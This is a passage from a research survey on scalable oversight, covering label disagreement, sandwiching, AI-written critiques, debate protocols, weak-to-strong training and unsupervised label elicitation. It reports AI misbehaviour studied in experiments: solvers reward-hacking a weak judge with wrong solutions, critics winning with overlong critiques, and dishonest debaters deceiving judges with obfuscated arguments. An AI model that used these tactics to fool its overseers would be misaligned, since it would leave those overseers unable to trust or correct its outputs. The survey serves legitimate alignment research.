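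A model's score against expert labels can be higher than the rate at which the experts agree with each other. Suppose two people label yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always gives the true answer matches each of them on 80%. It would match the majority vote of five such people on 94%.

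A model can become more accurate than its labellers because unrelated mistakes partly cancel out in training. For example, labellers might answer yes to about 800 of 1,000 very similar questions whose true answer is yes, and no to the other 200 or so, with no pattern to the mistakes. A model that can't predict which labels are wrong does best by answering yes every time, so it is right more often than the labellers. But if the labellers all learned the same false rule, their mistakes follow a pattern, and the model learns it too.

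Richie and colleagues used two simulated labellers, whose answers were partly random, to test whether a model can agree with labellers more than they agree with each other. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the labellers, who scored 0.58 against each other. The model also exceeded the labellers' agreement when they had different standards, because it learned a compromise closer to each labeller than they were to each other. It could fall below their agreement when it lacked information they used or when its answers were noisy. These were simple simulations, but Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that exceeded human agreement.

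Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 on HealthBench mostly reflects disagreement among physicians, which caps the achievable score. With two physicians per case, a grader that matched every unanimous verdict would also match one physician in every split, and so agree with about 89% of all verdicts. Its macro F1 would be between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it handled the splits. GPT-4.1's score is below that range, so it probably also made mistakes on cases where the physicians agreed.

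Models can also score higher than experts do. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote HealthBench responses without AI scored 13%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 60%. Part of the gap may come from length, since 39% of the criteria concern completeness and a busy physician is likely to write less.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should keep disagreement in labels because it often reflects hard cases or several plausible answers, although some labels are errors. For example, a patient deciding whether to start a drug would want to know that two of five specialists would wait. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) adds that models trained on combined labels may reproduce the majority's view and hide real uncertainty. It reports models' results separately for items people agree on and items they don't.

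The case for treating disagreement as noise is that people also disagree with themselves, as the crowdworkers in *Consistency is Key* did. Experts do too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline condition, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Suppose five doctors all favour starting a drug, but each gives the opposite answer 15% of the time through inattention. They will split 3–2 on about 14% of such questions, and a project that keeps those splits will record careless errors as differences of medical opinion.

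Which side is right depends on why the experts differ on a particular item. Asking them again later, supplying missing facts, or letting them read each other's reasons can resolve some disagreements. We can't tell from HealthBench whether physicians disagreed by chance or had settled differences of judgment, because no physician judged the same case twice.

A split that remains after all of this is worth keeping, but it doesn't show that both answers are right. New evidence could still prove one of the two archaeologists wrong about the Bronze Age collapse. Until then, a label distribution shows how opinion in the field is divided, not the probability that each answer is true.

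## Helping a weaker judge with critiques and debate

Experts can settle a disputed answer only if at least one of them can follow the evidence. On harder questions, the person judging between two answers may know less than the AI systems that produced them. Researchers have tried to help these judges with critiques written by AI and with debates between AI systems.

### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to practise supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, while people can still check the outcome. The design "sandwiches" a model between people who are worse than it at some task and people who are better. The less capable group has to get the model to perform as well as it would if the more capable group supervised it.

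In one of Cotra's examples, people fluent in English and French train a model to translate, using their own demonstrations and feedback. People who know only one of the languages then try to match the result. They might get help from models that explain difficult terms, split the work into small pieces, or ask the model to justify its choices in simpler language. They can't get help from the experts. In a reply to a reader, Cotra said the post should have stressed more strongly that all expert data must be kept out of the training.

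Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied, and then the experts evaluate the result. In the outer loop, the researchers change the kind of help and start again. They aim to find a method that works on the first attempt without the experts' check.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a recent study in which non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements, measures success by the gap between non-expert and expert supervision (2026). For a question-answering task, this can be written as:

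share of the gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the only help participants got was a conversation with a chatbot. On MMLU, they scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, which closed about 55% of the gap to the published estimate of 90% for experts. On QuALITY, they had five minutes to answer questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. They scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, which closed 63% of the gap to the 93.5% scored by people without a time limit. The model's own best scores were 65.6% on MMLU and 66.9% on QuALITY, so people and model together did better than either did alone.

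Participants' confidence grew faster than their accuracy. On MMLU, their confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, and this helped them work out which ways of questioning the model were reliable. Someone supervising a system on questions without known answers wouldn't have that feedback.

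The benefit may not last as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two similar studies on topics where participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. Neither found an overall advantage for people who received help. People can improve a chatbot's answers by catching its arithmetic mistakes, but when a model is nearly always right, overruling it will often make its answers worse.

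Cotra thinks that methods that work when a model's ability is between that of non-experts and experts have a good chance of still working when the model becomes slightly better than the best experts. One commenter on the post was more doubtful, comparing the non-expert to a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. Even after centuries of this practice, the commenter argued, an owner who also knows the law would usually end up with a better contract.

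### Model-written critiques

A specific criticism is often easier to check than a whole answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out faults in summaries. They asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. People with the critiques listed about 50% more faults.

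Some of these extra faults might not have been real, because people may accept a plausible complaint without checking it. To test this, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries and record the intended flaw in advance. These people later judged whether others' critiques were valid. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| | Without help | With model critiques |
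|---|---|---|
| Found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The share of invalid critiques hardly changed, but their number rose by about 70%. The increase matters little to someone listing possible faults, but a judge who has to accept or reject an answer may reject a good one because of a single invalid critique.

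At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, learned mostly from code that contractors had sabotaged:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and describes it, after checking that an existing critic misses it at least once in three attempts.
2. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code.
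3. A reward model learns to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

When contractors had a description of the planted bug, which serves as a small answer key, they agreed with each other more about which critiques were better.

CriticGPT found many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist, and it reported more of them, along with more real ones, when its critiques were longer. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a setting that controls how many passages the critic comments on.

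Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. So people in these teams were more useful for rejecting bad complaints than for finding new bugs.

Newer models still need this kind of filter. *Trust, but Don't Verify* asked five models to review claims that each had a known flaw. In a sample of 100 reviews (2026), a human annotator found that 44 identified the flaw and 56 objected to something else. If a critic always objects, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to work out whether the objection is correct. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to help the judge do this.

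### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and both may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and training makes each system better at winning.

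In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

The judge never sees a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. If both players are strong, each will attack the other's weakest point, so the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they could have followed. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play, without understanding the moves.

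This approach depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because a capable opponent would expose its lies. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, and it could hold for some subjects but not others.

They also show how much a limited judge could achieve in theory. Let H be a judge that can carry out any reasonably short calculation, and let H = 1 mean that Alice wins. With one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, Alice has a winning strategy on question q if:

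∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

That is, she can say something that Bob has no good reply to. Each further round adds another pair of "there exists" and "for all". If the number of rounds can grow in proportion to some power of the question's length, perfect players can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly in an enormous amount of time. A judge who only checks a single explanation is limited to problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

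For example, suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. She then has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers.

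The first experiment used handwritten digits. Two players, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, could see the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the players. Part of this gain came from the format, because the classifier chose among ten digits when the pixels were random and between two when the players chose them. But the player arguing for a false digit could pick whichever one was most likely to succeed.

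Irving and colleagues' first worry was that people might believe what they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts, Bob's refutation may depend on facts the judge doesn't believe.

### Debates about a hidden text

To test whether having an opponent matters, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert or model argues for an assigned answer. In the usual version, the assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions.

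In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran both with human judges on difficult QuALITY questions. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the arguments and any short passages the debaters chose to quote. Most of the 19 participants were members of New York University's debating team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges, but used only AI debaters, and used both people and weaker models as judges.

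| Debaters | Judges | Accuracy after debate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% after consultancy |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% after consultancy |
| AI models (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 60% without help |
| AI models (Khan and colleagues) | Weaker models | 76% | 48% without help |

Michael and colleagues found that skilled human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of the sessions where they argued for the wrong answer. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). This helps explain why debates with GPT-4 did no better than consultancy, since an opponent is most useful when the other side can lie convincingly.

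In both studies, an honest debater could win by quoting the passage that settled the question. Human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so debate found evidence efficiently. But a judge who has all the evidence and can't follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy shrank in earlier experiments when the judge could read the passage.

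Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than the judge answering alone.

The two comparisons differ because consultancy with assigned answers is a weak baseline. Suppose a model knows the right answer 90% of the time, and the judge always accepts the answer it defends. The judge will be right 90% of the time if the model chooses which answer to defend, but only 50% of the time if the answer is assigned by coin toss. Debate can therefore beat assigned consultancy and still be less useful than asking the model for its answer.

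### Trials with current models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with people, which had 507 participants. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither copy had access to a text hidden from the participants. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, so that the researchers could see whether debate corrected it.

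Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results are encouraging but weaker than they may seem. The debate group had only 92 people, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 afterwards, so its final accuracy is not clearly better than chance. That accuracy was 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +24. The debate group had also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve.

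Combining several people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants' answers and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve the results further. Confident judgments were also more often correct. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

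Model judges gave mixed results. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 (a change that could be due to chance) and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they were poor stand-ins for a judge who needs help.

Elasky and colleagues studied reasoning more directly, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles on which the judge saw everything. One model proposed a solution, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model then judged whether it was correct. The critic's disagreement was informative because the critic could have agreed. The measure was again macro F1, and the baseline was a version of consultancy in which the model defends its own answer.

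Debate helped three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points, and made no difference to the other two. Where it helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without checking which side was right. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to use debate can first measure whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

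In these tests, the critic's first statement brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One good critique may therefore be enough for a judge who only needs to assess a finished answer.

### Training models by debate

The original proposal was to use debate to train AI systems to give honest answers. This demands more of the judge, because a model in training will find and repeat whatever wins, including tricks, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Debate is meant to prevent the supervisor's mistakes, whereas in weak-to-strong training a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, mistakes included.

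In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. One model acted as both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which criticised it. A weaker judge then voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the solution was right, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the reference answers only to measure the results.

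Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained directly on the reference answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

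The two-point gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic could also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew very long and convinced the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left the critic less space to explain a subtle error. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, letting the solver reply helped make up for the judge's weakness. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than Elasky and colleagues' tests of finished models suggest.

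### Arguments too long to refute

For debate to work, the honest side must be able to find the flaw in a false argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the 2018 theory of debate let the honest debater take an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side takes exponentially many.

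In 2020, Beth Barnes described a related difficulty, the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument with many steps, one of which is false, and neither side can find the false one. For example, suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe.

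Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he would have to factor x to find out which. If he guesses, he has about a 1% chance of picking the right range. The judge sees a 100-step argument and an opponent who can't show which step is wrong. In the debate about counting primes, by contrast, Bob could count the primes in each half and tell which number was wrong.

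The judge can't reject every long argument that survives, because a true claim may also need 100 steps, and an honest debater's argument for it would look much the same.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras change Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice can then challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

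In a simplified version of the example, Bob gives each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. If the claims were independent, the chance that all 100 are true would be 0.99^100, or 37%, so Alice's conclusion no longer looks secure. To defend it, she has to show that one of Bob's estimates is badly wrong. But she doesn't know where the factor is either, so the most she can do is choose a range she can check and show that its probability should have been 100% rather than 99%.

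An honest Alice would have the same problem if x were prime and she used this argument. The protocol's guarantee therefore depends on a stability assumption, which is that the honest side has an argument whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its steps are slightly wrong. A proof that needs all 100 of its doubtful steps to hold is unstable, while several separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion may be stable. For the prime number, Alice could use the quick test instead. In other fields, some true claims may have only unstable arguments, and an honest debater could lose when defending them.

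The guarantee also assumes the two sides have similar computing power. Bob's probabilities need only be accurate enough that an opponent like Alice can't tell them from the right ones. With q claims, the proof limits the error from further obfuscation to 1/q² per claim, so 100 claims can add at most 1% in total.

Even then, the judge must be right about the small claims on which the debate ends, and training must find the strategies that the theory describes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might use debate to argue that a system is safe. According to Elasky and colleagues, that argument also assumes that training converges and that the model explores enough alternatives. Experiments so far don't settle whether any of these conditions hold, because human debaters and current models may not have found the best dishonest strategies.

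### How wrong keys distort the results

All the accuracies in these trials are rates of agreement with an answer key. Suppose a judge finds the true answer to two-option questions with probability a, and a share e of the keyed answers are wrong. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

When 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a judge who is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and a perfect judge would score 90%. Of the first judge's 82 points, 81 come from correct answers to questions with correct keys, and 1 comes from wrong answers that match wrong keys.

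Errors in the answer key also make critiques and debate look less useful, because they multiply the measured difference between any two methods by 1 − 2e, where e is the key's error rate. If debate raises true accuracy from 70% to 85%, a key with 10% errors shows a gain of 12 points instead of 15. A study would need roughly 50% more judgments to detect the smaller gain as reliably.

Michael and colleagues, unusually, estimated the effect. After each session, they asked the debaters whether the keyed answer was really correct, and concluded from the replies that even an ideal judge would score only about 92.5%. If 7.5% of the keys were wrong and the formula applied, the judges' true accuracy would be about 90% after debate and 78% after consultancy, instead of the measured 84% and 74%. Bad questions accounted for 13% of the judges' mistakes in debates but only 4% in consultancies. These percentages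 represent only a few sessions, but a difference in this direction is expected, because judges make fewer errors of their own with a better method, so bad questions cause a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

The formula may not fit this experiment exactly, because Michael and colleagues told judges to choose the answer the question's writer had marked correct. A judge could therefore score higher by learning which mistakes question writers tend to make. This is reasonable when the aim is to match the answer key, but it is a different skill from working out which answer is true.

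The distortion is much larger when the unaided judge shares the key's mistakes. Suppose again that 10% of the keys are wrong, each reflecting a common misconception. Without debate, the judge falls for all of these misconceptions and answers 70% of the other questions correctly. With debate, the judge answers 90% of both kinds of question correctly.

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
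| Judge alone | 63% | 73% |
| Judge with debate | 90% | 82% |
| Gain | 27 points | 9 points |

In this case, debate's greatest success is to correct a widespread false belief, and the experiment counts each correction as a failure.

How researchers select questions affects which flawed answer keys remain. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* keeps only questions on which two expert models disagree when they answer independently, so each defends the answer it chose. If a key is plainly wrong but both models answer correctly, they agree and the question drops out. The models are more likely to disagree on ambiguous questions, so those are more likely to remain, and a judge's score on the selected set may depend partly on which reading of the question the key's writer intended.

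Elasky and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing tasks with answers that a program can check, after finding that most other benchmarks were saturated or had noisy labels. A faulty program can still pass an incomplete set of tests, so for their programming tasks they used a version of the problems with extra test cases, which reject more of the faulty solutions. GPQA once appealed to researchers in this area because of its gap between experts and non-experts, but it has no such check on its answers.

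## Training on weak labels, easy questions or no labels

Critiques and debate help only if the judge usually chooses the right answer. If people can't judge the answers even with that help, developers can train the model on labels that contain many mistakes, train it only on easier questions that people label well, or let it label the questions itself. All three approaches assume that a model trained on human writing can already tell right answers from wrong ones, at least in part, and that further training only has to bring out this ability, a process researchers call elicitation.

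### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the fallible human supervisor with a small AI model. Their experiment at OpenAI has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new questions. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

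The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

The tests used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks with two possible answers, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling (predicting which chatbot response people prefer). Reward modelling is the closest of these to how companies supervise chatbots, and it had the worst results.

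| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in model size |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
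| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training on the conversations first, without the preferences: 10 to 20 points more |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. This is surprising, because a small model's mistakes tend to follow a pattern that a student can learn. Suppose a supervisor grades mathematical solutions and accepts nearly every long, neat one. The student could learn to recognise either correct solutions or long, neat ones, and the second rule fits the labels better.

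Burns and colleagues found clear signs of such copying. Students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if the students repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have added about 5 points to the PGR, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

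The method that worked best on the language tasks rewards the student for trusting its own answer. In simplified form, training minimises:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the weak label + α × mismatch with the student's own answer

Suppose the weak label is "false", the student leans towards "true", and α is 0.75. If mismatch is measured by cross-entropy, the loss is lowest when the student gives "true" a probability of 75%. If α were 0, the loss would be lowest at 0%. The extra term reduced copying but slightly lowered the scores of smaller students, probably because their own answers were less reliable.

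Students may copy more mistakes from human supervisors than from small models. Larger students repeated fewer of the small models' mistakes, perhaps because their earlier training had not shown them how small models go wrong. That training did include many human mistakes. If a misconception appears in thousands of textbooks, a model can predict when a person will make it, and predicting the person's answer then fits the labels better than giving the true one. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their results may be too optimistic. They also note that the students may have seen material much like the test questions before the experiment.

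Later work has mostly found limits. On two-option questions, a student's accuracy can exceed its supervisor's by at most the share of questions on which they disagree. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student agrees with it on 85% of questions, the student can score at most 75%. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and warns against training the student for too long. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that reward models trained on a weaker model's preferences can improve on familiar data but lose those gains when the kind of preference changes.

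*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards generated by the model itself. Success depended largely on the state of the model before this training. Models whose rewards quickly reached a plateau had memorised answers, and their written reasoning didn't support those answers. Training them first on examples of worked reasoning restored their ability to handle new questions, whereas more reinforcement learning was unlikely to help. Weak labels therefore seem to work best when the model already has most of the ability it needs.

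### Training only on easy questions

If people label easy questions well and hard ones badly, a developer can leave out the hard labels and hope that the model generalises. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much this costs with a ratio similar to PGR:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

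All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on none.

In tests with the open model Llama-2-70b, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. The four benchmarks covered school science, college science and mathematics, general-knowledge questions that combine several facts, and grade-school word problems. The training was often just eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues conclude that these examples mainly draw out knowledge the model already has, since so few can't teach college physics.

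Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones when the hard labels are unreliable. The model did better on college questions after training on high-school questions with 10% of the labels wrong than after training on college questions with 20% wrong. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam suggest that 20% is a realistic error rate for very hard questions.

Recovery can fall when the training questions are much easier than the test questions. On college questions, it was 74% after training on eighth-grade science and 57% after training on third-grade science. The gap between questions experts can check and unsolved research problems may be wider still, and nobody can measure recovery on those problems without the answers.

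Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used the easy questions to train a grader instead of a solver, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The grader learned from solutions to levels 1–3, then scored a model's solutions step by step on problems from all five levels.

The grader can also be used to weight votes. Suppose a model solves a problem five times. Three solutions give the answer 12, with grades of 0.2 each, and two give 15, with grades of 0.7 and 0.6. A simple majority vote gives 12, but adding up the grades for each answer gives 15, by 1.3 to 0.6. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% this way. Majority votes over 256 attempts by similar models reached 43–46%. The advantage of weighting was greater on the harder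 problems.

The grader can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A smaller model trained this way scored 34.0%, slightly above the previous best of 33.0% for a model trained on all levels. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems (levels 1–3), but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones (levels 4–5). Judging by these scores, about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the model solved about three more of them. The experiment therefore supports using a grader trained on easy problems to choose between solutions to hard ones more strongly than it supports using the grader to teach a model to solve them.

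### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no outside labels at all. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model search for a set of labels that are easy to predict from one another and don't contradict each other. The score of a set of labels D is:

U(D) = α × Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

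Here y_i is the label of example x_i, P is the probability the model gives that label after seeing all the other labelled examples, and α sets the weight on predictability. Without the second term, giving every example the same label could earn a high score.

One of their illustrations uses two pairs of opposite statements. The first pair is about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the second is about whether writing correct code or cheating on software tests is more harmless. Only one statement in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two are mixed, for example favouring honesty but also cheating, so one label doesn't predict the other well. The other two favour good conduct in both pairs or bad conduct in both. Both of these sets are consistent, and the model chooses the first only because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

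No computer could try every set of labels for thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical link to those already labelled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
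5. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount d, accept the change with probability e^(−d/T).
6. Lower the "temperature" T and return to step 2.

T starts at 10, so at first the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 1 about 90% of the time. After 10,000 steps, T is about 1 and the search accepts such a change 36% of the time. Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck with its first random labels. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

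The researchers then trained models on the finished labels. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on other labels.

| Task | Trusted or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
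| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The Alpaca row compares against ordinary human labels, and the other rows compare against the benchmarks' own labels. The blog task matters most for scalable oversight, because human annotators were right only 60% of the time. ICM labels nearly matched the bloggers' records of their gender, so the model had a skill that its potential supervisors lacked.

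Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on ICM labels. It did as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so the assistant with the higher score may not have been right more often.

### When a coherent answer is wrong

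ICM finds labels that follow some rule the pretrained model can easily predict. Labeling by truth is one such rule, but so is labeling by what most people believe or by what a particular political party says. For example, a model trained only on physics texts from 1880 could label as true every statement that assumes the luminiferous aether exists, and as false every statement that denies it. These labels would be consistent and easy to predict from one another, so the search would keep them.

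*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives theoretical support for the same condition. It treats ICM and debate as ways to make a model's answers more probable when taken together, and shows that such self-improvement succeeds when the model's initial probabilities are close to those of the process that generated the data. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA suggests that a large model's initial probabilities can be good enough to separate the truth from common misconceptions, at least where its training data also contained the corrections.

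The search also fails when the model is unlikely to infer the intended rule. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. The test was deliberately unfair, but an organisation's safety policy could be similarly hard to infer.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for more realistic failures. Their closest substitute for ICM, which they didn't run, repeatedly uses the model's latest labels as examples for the next round of labelling. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found this method about as accurate as ICM, with much less compute. They also tested simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, some trained without labels and one trained on the easy task of saying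 which of two numbers is larger.

In a test on political statements from a fact-checking website, the labels were meant to mark factual correctness, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better. On mathematics problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Distractions that are more prominent to the model therefore do more harm, and another person's opinion is very prominent.

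The methods were also too confident. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no factual answer, the methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics. This would be a serious fault in a tool for checking answer keys, because the tool would give firm labels to questions on which experts legitimately disagree.

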